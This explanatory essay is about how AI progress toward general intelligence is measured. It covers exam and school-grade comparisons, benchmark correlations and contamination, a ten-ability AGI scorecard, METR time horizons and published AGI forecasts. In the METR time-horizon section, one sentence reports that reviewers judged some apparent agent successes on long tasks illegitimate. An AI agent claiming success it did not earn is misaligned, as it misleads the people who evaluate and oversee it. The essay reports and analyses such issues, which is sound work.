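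To estimate the actual effect, the team compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's staff reported in 2026 that a more recent model made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. The team thinks "four times" is very likely too high.

The result is less reassuring than it looks, because the threshold depends on the rate of algorithmic progress, which is uncertain. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that methods improve sixfold a year. At that rate, with the rest of the calculation unchanged, the threshold falls from 15% to about 9%. The estimated effect of 9% per point is also an average. If the first eight points made staff 1.2 times as productive and the last eight made them 3.3 times as productive, the recent effect would be about 15% per point.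 Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect to be rising. Two of them write in METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026) that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Several things could stop such an acceleration. Experiments need computing power no matter how quickly a model can propose them, and an AI that is good at making code faster may not be good at finding new designs. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to an apple-picking robot that is useful but so far mostly picks the low-hanging fruit.

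The NanoGPT speedrun offers a way to test whether AI progress is self-sustaining. METR gave six AI models the code of a record from March 2026, which contestants had already optimised heavily, and a budget of up to $10,000. The Decoder reports that AI agents have so far made only small contributions to the contest. They might still do well on a new problem, where many easy improvements remain. But if a model found another large speed-up over the March record, that would be much stronger evidence of self-sustaining progress than AI doing a rising share of routine work.

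## Grading AI systems by school years and human exams

People who describe new models to the public often use school years, because a measure like "six times less computation for the same capability" is hard to picture. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, wrote in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, that OpenAI's models had gone from "~preschooler to ~smart high-schooler abilities in 4 years" between GPT-2 and GPT-4. He expected another jump of that size by 2027. At the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, said GPT-3 had felt like talking to a high-school student, GPT-4 to a college student and GPT-5 to "a PhD-level expert", according to the BBC's *OpenAI claims GPT-5 model boosts ChatGPT to 'PhD level'*. He also said that GPT-5 was not AGI, as Albergotti (2025) reported in *OpenAI debuts GPT-5, calling it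 ‘major upgrade’ from previous models*.

Aschenbrenner put GPT-3 in elementary school and GPT-4 in high school, each a stage lower than Altman did. Neither specified what a model would have to do to move up a stage, so it is hard to say which of them was wrong. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, calls Aschenbrenner's grade for GPT-4 a "leap of faith". His forecast depends on that grade, and a jump from preschool to high school has no definite size unless the grades are clearly defined.

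Exam results raise the same problem as impressions, though they seem more reliable. When a candidate passes an exam, people infer much more than that the candidate answered those questions correctly. A reader can check whether a machine's pass supports the same inferences by working out why they hold for people and whether that reason applies to the machine.

### Why a grade tells us something about a person

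In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, so a good grade in physics is some evidence of ability in history. Statisticians describe this pattern with a common factor, a single weighted total of the scores that accounts for as much of their variation as possible. In people, it typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variation, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026).

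School subjects build on one another, so an employer who sees a pass in calculus can assume the applicant knows fractions. Candidates also don't have time to memorise an answer to every possible question, so a law student's score on forty questions is a fair guide to how she would do on the rest.

The evidence is weak for the common belief that hard study trains the mind in general. In 1901 Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth had people practise judging the areas of rectangles until they became much more accurate. On other shapes of the same size, the same people improved less than half as much. In 1924 Thorndike reported that, among more than 8,000 high-school pupils, the choice of subjects made little difference to gains on a reasoning test.

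Later studies of far transfer, the effect of learning on tasks quite unlike the ones practised, mostly support him. In 2016 Monica Melby-Lervåg, Thomas Redick and Charles Hulme combined the results of 87 publications on working-memory training. People improved at memory tasks like those they had practised, but showed no convincing improvement in reasoning, reading or arithmetic compared with people who had spent the time on another activity. Giovanni Sala and colleagues (2019) pooled earlier meta-analyses of memory training, video games, music and chess, and found a far-transfer effect of about zero after correcting for placebo effects and unpublished results. But Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob estimated in 2018 that an extra year of ordinary schooling raises intelligence-test scores by one to five points.

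An employer can therefore learn little from a law degree about how much studying law improved the graduate's other abilities. The degree is informative mostly because people who pass tend to have been generally able beforehand, and because every graduate has ordinary human abilities, such as remembering the next day what a client said. The exam does not test these ordinary abilities because examiners can take them for granted.

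### Whether models' test scores rise together

AI models' scores on different benchmarks, or standard tests, correlate strongly. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks, and 0.68 even between benchmarks of different kinds. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. Krakauer's equivalent figure was 90%, for 19 models on five benchmarks. These figures are higher than the human ones, but they don't necessarily mean that a good exam result tells us even more about a model than about a person.

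How strongly test scores correlate depends on the group being compared. If we gave a reading test and a long-jump test to children aged five to fifteen, the scores would correlate strongly because older children do better at both. Among ten-year-olds, the correlation would mostly disappear. A group of AI models can resemble the mixed-age group, since newer models generally have more computing power, more data and better methods behind them, which raise most scores together.

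When Krakauer removed the straight-line trend over release dates, the common factor's share fell from 90% to 77%. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) made a similar adjustment with a larger sample, 96 model configurations on twelve benchmarks. A configuration is one model at one setting, such as high or low reasoning effort, so some models appear more than once. Release date explained about half of the variation in the main factor. Removing its influence lowered that factor's share of the variation the benchmarks have in common from 74.5% to about 60%. Newer models being better at everything therefore explains only part of the correlation.

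A single factor also misses some of the differences between models. Zhu found that several factors predicted a model's score on a benchmark left out of the calculation slightly better than one did, although this depended on the statistical method. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) found that two factors gave the best predictions for 84 models and 133 benchmarks. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the second factor distinguishes models that are good at acting as agents but weak at vision and mathematics, though it is only borderline significant.

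Krakauer thinks the common factor is breaking up as developers specialise. On four benchmarks, its share fell from 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% among those released from September 2024. The break-up is possible but not established, because the later group contains only four models, as he acknowledges, and Zhu still found one dominant factor in data from July 2026.

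None of these analyses can detect when every model lacks an ability. If all 96 configurations scored zero on a test of remembering last week's instructions, the test would show no variation and would drop out of the calculation, leaving the common factor looking just as strong. These studies give good reason to expect that a model with high scores on eleven benchmarks will do well on a twelfth of the same general type, but no reason to expect that it has the abilities human examiners take for granted.

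### Hard questions right, easy ones wrong

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) tested for many of those abilities in *A Definition of AGI*. GPT-4, released in 2023, got full marks for writing paragraphs but none for tasks with letters, such as saying which letter is missing from "do_r". A person who writes good paragraphs can nearly always fill in the missing letter. GPT-4 received text as tokens rather than letters, so a language model can learn to write without first learning to spell.

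GPT-5 fixed the problem with letters and got full marks in calculus. It still got no marks for reasoning about shapes, such as recognising an object after it has been turned, or for working out an unstated sorting rule from feedback of "right" or "wrong". AI researchers call this kind of profile jagged. The progress on letters shows that a particular gap can close quickly, but a model that can do calculus may still lack other abilities that a calculus student has.

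An exam percentile can also mislead, because it depends on who else took the exam. In March 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had scored around the top 10% of candidates on a simulated bar exam. Eric Martínez pointed out that this estimate appeared to use a February sitting, which many people take because they failed in July. He estimated that the same answers would place GPT-4 below the 69th percentile of July candidates overall, and at about the 48th on the essays.

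### What the model had seen before the exam

A language model's training data may include the exam paper, the answers and forum discussions of both. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) lists this contamination among the factors that distort scores. It is hard for outsiders to prove because few developers publish their training data, but indirect tests exist.

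In June 2025, Shanchao Liang and two colleagues devised a test for memorisation on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. They gave models only the description of a bug, without a list of the project's files, and asked which file contained it. The best accuracy was 76% on the benchmark and at most 53% on bugs from projects outside it. Guessing from the wording should work about equally well on both, so the difference suggests that the models had memorised something about the benchmark's projects.

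An exam written after the model was trained is a cleaner test. In March 2025, researchers gave several leading models the six problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad within hours of the problems' release and had experts mark the proofs. Some of the models were doing very well in competitions that require only a final number, but most scored below 5% on the proofs, a weakness that older results had hidden. That July, experimental systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind showed real progress by reaching the gold-medal standard on new problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

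Even with new questions, a model's exam score can be less informative than a person's, because people can only prepare so much. A developer can train a model on a million problems of the type an exam uses without including any question from the exam itself. The model's score then fairly measures how well it solves that type of problem. How well the score predicts performance in the rest of the subject depends on transfer, which should not be assumed for a model any more than for Thorndike's pupils.

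### Ten abilities and one total

Hendrycks and colleagues propose a more systematic grade. They define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult, and they measure it with tests adapted from the ones psychologists give people. They take their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which sorts human mental abilities into a general factor, broad abilities and many narrow ones. They chose ten broad abilities and gave each 10 points out of 100.

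| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens when a glass bottle falls on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in geometry or calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around fixed dates and flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
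| Long-term memory storage | Recall a shopping list from an earlier conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Count the people in a picture | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy out as much of a passage as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

This is a better guide than "PhD level" because it directly tests abilities that human exams leave out. The most important example is the zero for long-term memory storage, which reflects an inability to keep learning after training. No exam in law or physics would have revealed it. Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that a strength can hide a weakness, as when a model with a very long context seems to remember a project but loses everything when the session ends.

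The total score is less useful than the scores for each ability. One system could have full marks only in knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, memory retrieval and speed, and another only in reasoning, working memory, memory storage, vision and hearing. Both would score 50%, but they would have no abilities in common. The first could answer a nurse's questions about drug doses. The second might keep watch on a ward and remember how each patient had been the night before, but it would not know what any of the drugs were for.

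*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that averaging lets strengths make up for gaps. A simple way to reduce this is to change the kind of average:

total = ((*x*₁^*p* + *x*₂^*p* + … + *x*₁₀^*p*) / 10)^(1/*p*)

Each *x* is the share of marks earned for one ability, and *p* sets how far strengths can compensate for weaknesses. With *p* = 1, the total is the ordinary average. With *p* = 0.5, GPT-5's score falls from 57% to 49% and GPT-4's from 27% to 15%. As *p* approaches 0, the total for any system that scores zero on one ability also approaches zero. The right *p* depends on whether the work in question can be done without the missing ability, so it can't be derived from the mathematics alone.

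The score also depends on the chosen weights. If vision, hearing and speed don't count, GPT-5 has 44 marks out of 70, or 63%. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) takes its abilities from the same psychological theory but gives half the weight to sensing and movement, so a system with no body could never score above 50%. Hendrycks and colleagues left out physical abilities because they wanted to measure the mind. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) counts six physical or sensory abilities, including smell and touch, that Hendrycks's group dropped from a standard list of sixteen.

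*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes the fairest criticism. The list of abilities is fairly stable because it comes from a theory that AI researchers cannot revise to suit themselves, but graders still choose the weights, the method of adding up scores and the rules about memory. A grader who lets a model use saved notes, for instance, might give it some marks for memory storage. The team concedes much of this. They call equal weights one of many reasonable choices, say that the total could be misleading, and recommend reporting the whole profile. They also note that a system could score 90% and still have a form of amnesia.

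GPT-5's score of 57% no longer describes the leading models. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. GPT-6 Astra has learned the games of ARC-AGI-3 without instructions, which resembles the sorting-rule task on which GPT-5 scored zero, so Astra would probably earn the mark for that task. But the task is worth only one mark in a hundred, and Astra's total can't be worked out without grading its other abilities too.

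### The case that breadth is enough

Some researchers think this attention to gaps sets the wrong standard. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answer yes. They assume that people have general intelligence, in varying degrees, and ask what we require of a person before we say so. We look for competence across many fields, not perfection or expertise in everything, which nobody has. They argue that if a machine shows the same breadth and depth, it deserves the same description, however it acquired its abilities.

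Briefly's *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* reproduces part of Chen and colleagues' evidence, including the olympiad medals, help with proving theorems, scientific hypotheses that experiments later confirmed, and solutions to problems from doctoral exams. In a Turing test in March 2025, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. Chen and colleagues object to critics who move to a new requirement after each success. In a passage quoted in *Does AI Already Have Human Level Intelligence?* (2026), they write that these critics' hypotheses amount to "a dogmatic commitment to perpetual scepticism".

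The complaint about moving requirements is fair, and so is the point that we don't usually ask how a person learned a skill before giving her credit for it. The Turing test is the weakest item on the list. The conversations lasted five minutes, and GPT-4.5 scored 73% when instructed to play a particular character but only 36% without those instructions.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google defends a similar view. According to Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, he separates how general a system is from how well it performs. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models were barely articulate but general, because people could ask them to do almost anything. In people, language is a separate faculty, and some patients who lose it through brain damage can still play chess. Language models don't separate language from reasoning so cleanly. If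 he is right, fluent language may be better evidence of other abilities in a model than in a person, and anyone who assumes the two are alike in this respect could underestimate the model.

Musser also reports two objections from early AGI researchers. Joscha Bach says that a truly intelligent system would not need to take in the entire internet. Ben Goertzel says that Astra does nothing he couldn't do, though it works faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. Chen and colleagues can answer Bach that he is judging how the system learned rather than what it can do. Goertzel's first point is an odd argument against human-level intelligence, because a system with only his abilities would surely have it. Todd makes a better objection in *Do we already have AGI?*, where he argues that models are still weaker than human experts at some especially important skills, such as doing original research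 or leading a company. This directly challenges the claimed breadth and depth, whatever way the system learned.

*Turing cycles* (2026), a response to the *Nature* article, objects that the article slips from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence" and concludes that the question itself is the bigger problem. Later events support this. On 6 September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, responded to Astra by posting "AGI has arrived". According to *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, by the consultancy Forrester, Gary Marcus, a co-author of the ten-ability definition, replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester then declared that AGI had arrived by its own criteria, although Astra met one of them only for the length of a single session.

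Chen and colleagues have a reasonable case if "general intelligence" is a summary of abilities that a system has already shown. Each result is then evidence only of the ability it tests, so it doesn't matter that a model's grade predicts less about its other abilities than a person's does. The mistake comes later, when someone reasons that because the system has human-level intelligence, it could learn to do a firm's accounts in a few months, as any intelligent trainee would. That conclusion assumes that abilities go together in the system as they do in people, an assumption Chen and colleagues were careful not to rely on when arguing for breadth.

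### When an assistant passes the accountancy exam

Suppose a provider advertises that its assistant scored 90% on last year's professional accountancy exam, and a firm wonders whether it can do the work of a newly qualified accountant. The firm can test it on this year's exam, written after the assistant's training ended. If it scores 78%, the drop might mean that it had seen last year's questions, or that this year's are harder. If human candidates' average fell only from 66% to 64%, difficulty probably explains about two of the twelve points. Since the questions that are hard for a model can differ from those that are hard for people, the firm should also change the names and figures in last year's questions and check whether the assistant still scores about 90%.

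Even 78% on a fresh paper may be well above the human average, and the firm can reasonably expect good answers to questions like those in the exam. It should then list what else it relies on a newly qualified accountant to do and test the assistant on each item separately, since the exam board could take these abilities for granted in human candidates. For example, the firm could test whether the assistant can read a creased receipt, whether it says when a figure is missing or makes one up, and whether it applies on Thursday the correction it received on Monday.

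## Judging the distance to general intelligence from the rate of progress

To predict when AI will reach general intelligence, a forecaster needs evidence about the remaining distance as well as the rate of progress. If this year's assistant can't read a creased receipt, next year's probably will, and the one after that may stop inventing missing figures. A firm that sees one gap after another close could easily conclude that it will soon have a complete accountant. People reason about AGI in the same way, and human learning makes the reasoning look sound. A parent who hears a child's first words can safely expect sentences within a year or two, but that is because billions of children have already made the same progress, so people know what comes next and roughly how long it takes. Nobody has watched an AI system develop all the way to AGI, so forecasters have no similar record to rely on.

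### From machine translation to the monkey in the tree

The philosopher and linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel learned to distrust early progress while working on machine translation. In January 1954, Georgetown University demonstrated a program that translated Russian sentences. Asia Times writes that the choice of favourable sentences misled people about the program's power, and that a damning official report a decade later led to drastic funding cuts. Bar-Hillel (1960) wrote that researchers had been optimistic early on because they had solved many problems rather easily, which made many of them feel that a working system was very close. They had solved the easy problems first, and the few that remained were very hard.

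Bar-Hillel later called this kind of reasoning the fallacy of the first step. According to Forbes' *Lessons Learned From Computer Conversations And Taming AI 70 Years Ago* (2023), he held that the distance from nothing to a bad performance is usually much shorter than the distance from a bad performance to a correct one. In a 1967 lecture he said that a chess program's making six or seven good opening moves doesn't show that it can play the rest of the game. The day before, Seymour Papert of MIT had told the same audience that a program by his colleague Richard Greenblatt already played like a talented person with at least two years' experience. Bar-Hillel conceded that he seemed to be wrong, and later went to MIT to play against it. The program answered within a second or so while the game followed the opening books. At move ten he chose a move that no expert would recommend, and the program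 calculated for a minute and a half and then made a hopeless mistake. Its good opening was poor evidence about the rest of the game because the later moves required a different ability.

Bar-Hillel applied the same test to machines that improve with practice. A well-known program had learned to play better checkers, but its inventor had supplied the rules and strategies, and training only changed how the program ranked them. In *Four Lectures on Algebraic Linguistics and Machine Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1962) called it "disastrous" to extrapolate from this program to translation. He also rejected the comparison with children, who master grammar by the age of four or five after hearing and speaking no more than a few hundred thousand utterances. In his view, they succeed because they are born with a capacity for language that took hundreds of millions of years to evolve.

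Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, lists four mistakes that she thinks make AI researchers overconfident. The first on her list, the first-step fallacy, is to assume that narrow and general intelligence lie on one continuum, so that any improvement at a narrow task brings general intelligence closer. She quotes the engineer Stuart Dreyfus, who compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards a flight to the moon. His brother Hubert, a philosopher, had made the same comparison in 1965, with a man instead of a monkey, in reply to two AI researchers who had defined progress as movement towards the ultimate goal.

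Her examples are IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, its question-answering system Watson, and GPT-3. Admirers had described each as a step, or a first step, towards something more general. Five years later, Deep Blue's methods have not led to a general system, while GPT-3's successors write programs and solve research problems in mathematics. GPT-3 was a step towards much broader abilities, whether or not the same approach leads to AGI. Nobody could have established this in 2020 just by observing that GPT-3 was better than GPT-2.

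### What the argument proves

The reasoning that Bar-Hillel and the Dreyfus brothers attacked has two premises and a conclusion:

1. AI systems once could do none of the things that make up general intelligence.
2. They can now do some of them, and they do more every year.
3. Therefore general intelligence is near.

To see what is missing, put progress on a scale:

time left = (*G* − *P*) / *r*

where *P* is the present position, *G* is the position of the goal and *r* is the speed. The premises supply *P* and *r*. The conclusion also requires a value for *G*, a reason to think that the goal lies on this scale at all, and a reason to think that the speed will hold. The monkey's progress is perfectly real, and the moon does lie in the direction it is climbing. But the moon is about 384,000 kilometres away, and climbing stops working at the top of the tree.

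The objection shows that steady progress doesn't prove AGI is near, but AGI could still be near. A sceptic who concludes from the objection that AGI is far off also needs a value for *G*, and doesn't have one.

Progress is still some evidence of how far away AGI is. Suppose a forecaster considers it equally likely that AGI is ten years away or fifty. She thinks steady gains on tests would have a 90% chance of occurring if it were ten years away and a 60% chance if it were fifty. Once she sees such gains, her probability that it is ten years away should rise from 50% to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6), or 60%. The change is small because she expected good progress either way.

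Dreyfus made the stronger claim that there was no reason to believe AI research was making progress towards general intelligence at all. To support this, he needed an independent argument that the method could not get there, and in 1965 he argued that intelligent behaviour could not be broken down into explicit, separate operations that a programmer writes out. This was a serious argument against the programs of the time. It has much less force against networks that learn from examples, because their programmers do not write out the operations, so anyone who repeats his conclusion today needs a new argument for it.

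### Two curves with different ceilings

The treetop has a counterpart in learning curves, namely the level at which improvement stops. Consider two systems whose scores after *t* months of development are

*A*(*t*) = 100 × (1 − e^(−0.05*t*))

*B*(*t*) = 50 × (1 − e^(−0.10*t*))

System A is heading for 100 points. System B will never pass 50, but it covers its shorter distance twice as quickly.

| Months | System A | System B |
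|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 4.8 |
| 3 | 13.9 | 13.0 |
| 10 | 39 | 32 |
| 20 | 63 | 43 |
| 40 | 86 | 49 |

Both systems start at 5 points a month, which is the ceiling multiplied by the rate. The ceiling affects only how soon the curve bends, and during the first few months the gap between the two scores is only about 0.125*t*² points, or about one point at three months. If a score can easily be off by two points, nobody can reliably tell the systems apart until well after that. Anyone who extends the early line will badly overestimate both.

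A ceiling is even harder to detect when growth is exponential. A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year reaches 32 after five years and 1,024 after ten. A logistic (S-shaped) curve that starts the same way but levels off at 1,000 reaches 31 after five years and 506 after ten. If it levelled off at a million instead, it would reach 1,023 after ten years. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* doesn't fit a logistic curve to its results because METR has seen no slowdown, and with only the left side of the curve, small differences in the data can produce wildly different ceilings. So the absence of a visible bend isn't evidence that there is no ceiling, and sceptics can't infer a ceiling from the graph either.

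A score can also stop rising because no system can get more than 100% on a test, however much it improves. Researchers who follow AI over many years therefore use measures that have no fixed maximum.

### What the main measures count

METR's time horizon is the best known of these. METR collected well over a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most of them it paid skilled people to do the work and recorded how long they took. It then has an AI agent attempt each task several times and fits a curve to the results. The curve has roughly this form:

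*p* = 1 / (1 + (*d*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person *d* minutes, and *β* sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. The chance is one half when *d* equals *h*, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. GPT-5's was 2 hours and 17 minutes on the original set of tasks. With *β* at about 0.8, the formula gives an 80% horizon of 24 minutes, close to the 25 minutes reported in *tdko's shortform*, a forum comment. Individual tasks near the 50% horizon can have very different chances of success. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

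The hours in a time horizon measure how long people take to do a task, not how long they spent learning to do it. METR's testers have about five years of relevant experience on average, which is not included. A horizon of two hours therefore doesn't place a model at any stage of a person's development. It also doesn't measure how long the agent runs, since agents usually finish much faster than people. A thousand one-hour problems in a row count as one-hour tasks, because a firm could divide them among a thousand people.

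The trend may be continuing, but the latest measurements are too uncertain to confirm it. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, has a horizon of about 12 hours, but the newsletter Understanding AI reported an interval from 5 to 66 hours and quoted METR's David Rein, who called the measurement "extremely noisy". In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026), the interval for that model runs from 8.5 to 55 hours, and only 5 of 228 tasks are at least 16 hours long. Reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate.

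Estimates of how fast the horizon is growing differ too. METR (2026), which began measuring with a larger set of tasks in January, found that the horizon had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. Metavert gives a doubling time of 129 days since 2023, after METR corrected an error in March. The next table projects each rate forward from a horizon of 16 hours.

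| Doubling time | Time to reach one working month (167 hours) | Time to reach one working year (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 10 months | 1.7 years |
| 129 days | 14 months | 2.5 years |
| 196 days | 22 months | 3.7 years |

These dates are surprisingly close together, but they are dates for reaching a horizon, and no one has shown which horizon would amount to AGI. METR explains why even a long horizon would not be enough. Its tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and they suit a newcomer to the project. In follow-up work, agents did substantially worse when people judged the whole result. METR also expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

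A kind of work that lags by a factor of 100 is 6.6 doublings behind, or about 2.3 years at 129 days per doubling. An optimist can therefore accept a very large gap and still expect AGI soon, provided that the lagging abilities grow at the same rate and meet no ceiling. METR found similar exponential trends in several other domains, but it could not measure a trend for work that nobody yet knows how to test.

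The Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses the method of Ho and colleagues, assigns each model a capability *C* and each test a difficulty *d* and a steepness *a*:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *d*)))

A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty scores 50% on it. Easy tests separate weak models and hard tests separate strong ones, so the scale can continue after models reach the maximum score on any one test. Epoch AI put GPT-4 at about 126 in March 2023 and GPT-5 at 150 in August 2025. Its page *GPT-6 Astra* gives that model 167 in September 2026. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

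This is good evidence of steady improvement on what the tests measure. But the index has no point marked AGI, and its numbers have no natural zero or unit. Epoch could double every value and halve every *a* without changing any predicted score. To say how many points remain before AGI, someone would need tests that only a generally intelligent system could pass, and scores from a system that had passed them.

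### How long it takes to cross the human range

People differ a great deal in ability, so the time machines take to go from beginner to expert level at a task might at least indicate how long the last stage of progress toward general intelligence will take. In *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* (2015), written for the research project AI Impacts, Grace found that chess programs took about four decades to go from beating beginners to beating the world champion, and backgammon programs took about two. Programs also seemed to be moving gradually through the range of human ability in Go, translation and driving. The clear exceptions were narrow or easy problems, such as arithmetic. Grace inferred that general AI would probably take some time to get from the competence of a minimum-wage worker to that of an AI researcher.

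FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems from Epoch AI. When Epoch launched the hardest level, Tier 4, in July 2025 with 50 research-level problems, the best score was about 5%. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% in September 2026 and then solved the one problem that no AI had solved before. Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that its scores no longer distinguish between strong models.

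The two percentages come from different versions of the problem set. In June 2026 Epoch published a corrected version with 43 Tier 4 problems, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Wrong answer keys would have lowered the early scores. But even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a score of 5% on the whole set would have been about 9% on the sound problems, so the corrections explain very little of the rise.

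The fourteen months still cover only progress near the top of the human range, where every Tier 4 problem lies. In 2020, the smaller versions of GPT-3 could hardly add three-digit numbers, and getting from there to Tier 4 took six years. That is much faster than progress in chess, and mathematics is not a narrow or easy problem.

Grace had suggested why progress in general AI might not follow the pattern seen in games. Chess programs gained only 30 to 60 Elo rating points from each doubling of hardware, while she calculated very roughly that people gain about 300 points for each doubling in brain size. A gain of 2,000 points would take about 44 doublings at 45 points each, but about seven at 300. A reader of her post added that the gap between a beginner and a champion comes partly from years of practice at one game, so it does not show how widely people differ in general ability.

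Mathematics also allows easy, repeated practice, which an election campaign does not, so the record supports a forecast only for some kinds of work. A system may now cross the human range in years where it can practise easily and get reliable feedback. Progress in chess and on FrontierMath is not much of a guide to how quickly AI will improve at work without those conditions.

### What a saturated test leaves out

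If AI systems saturate a test, anyone who said that machines could not do what it measures was wrong. In July 2025 a mathematician could reasonably have believed that AI systems would need many years to solve FrontierMath's Tier 4, and would have been wrong. The same is true of the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3. But a full score does not show whether a system has abilities that the test did not cover. FrontierMath's problems have definite answers and are chosen by somebody else. The benchmark does not test whether a system can choose a question worth a year's work, or remember why an approach failed two months earlier.

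Steve Newman, a software engineer, argues in *AI is Racing Forward*, a late 2024 post on Second Thoughts, that AI can be progressing very fast and still be a long way from general intelligence. He compares it to a speedboat crossing the Pacific. He also imagines a robot that wins Olympic gold in downhill skiing, then in gymnastics, swimming and climbing. It seems about to win everything, until someone notices that it has never entered an event with an opponent or a teammate. It follows plans made in advance and can't react to anyone. Newman thinks we judge AI in much the same way, because the tasks that are easiest to test are also the easiest to train on.

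His examples of untested work included managing a class of eight-year-olds, troubleshooting a weak team and reminiscing with an old friend. A reader replied that most of these show a lack of access, not of intelligence, and that a system given the team's emails and messages might diagnose the problem better than an average manager. The reply is partly right. A model that has never seen the emails hasn't failed at the task, so the lack of a result isn't evidence that AGI is far off or that the model would succeed. A firm can find out whether it would succeed only by giving it the emails.

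### Forecasts and their assumptions

Published forecasts for AGI differ by more than twenty years, partly because they concern different events.

| Forecast | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures (Kokotajlo) | AI surpasses the best human programmers | About the start of 2028 |
| *METR Time Horizons* | AGI | Median of three years from early 2026 |
| Metaculus | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
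| Metaculus | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AI better than a top-10% professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | 2050 |

AI Futures, the group behind *AI 2027*, assumes that the trend in time horizons will continue and that AI will increasingly speed up AI research. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) puts the doubling time of horizons at 4 to 4.5 months. The forecast date would be much later if horizons stopped growing, or if AIs with long horizons on software tasks were not good researchers. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* uses the same data and estimates that horizons are growing about tenfold a year. Its author expects slower growth from 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning makes up a sizeable share of spending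 on computation and can no longer expand so quickly.

Metaculus is a website where people forecast questions with fixed rules. Its dates above are from July 2026, when each question had at least 1,800 forecasters. The easier question requires a system to pass a short list of tests, including a school mathematics exam and an old video game. The harder one also requires it to assemble a model car from instructions. The four-year gap between the forecasts comes mostly from the extra requirements, and someone who rejects either list as a definition of AGI can ignore the date for that question.

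*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of an expert panel in April and May 2026. Superforecasters are people with unusually good records on earlier forecasting questions. The institute's definition of AGI is the most demanding of these, and its forecast dates, including the experts' median of 2050, assume that AGI arrives before 2100. The median panellist gave that an 80% chance, so a person who held both expert medians would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 40%, not 50%. Headlines that shorten this to "experts expect AGI in 2050" overstate the panel's confidence.

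Past forecasts give little reason to trust either side. Mitchell collected optimistic forecasts that failed. In 1960 Herbert Simon expected that within twenty years machines would do any work a man can do, and in 2016 *Business Insider* predicted ten million self-driving cars by 2020. DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg predicted in 2008 that AI would pass human level in the mid-2020s, which was either roughly right or too early, depending on the definition of human level.

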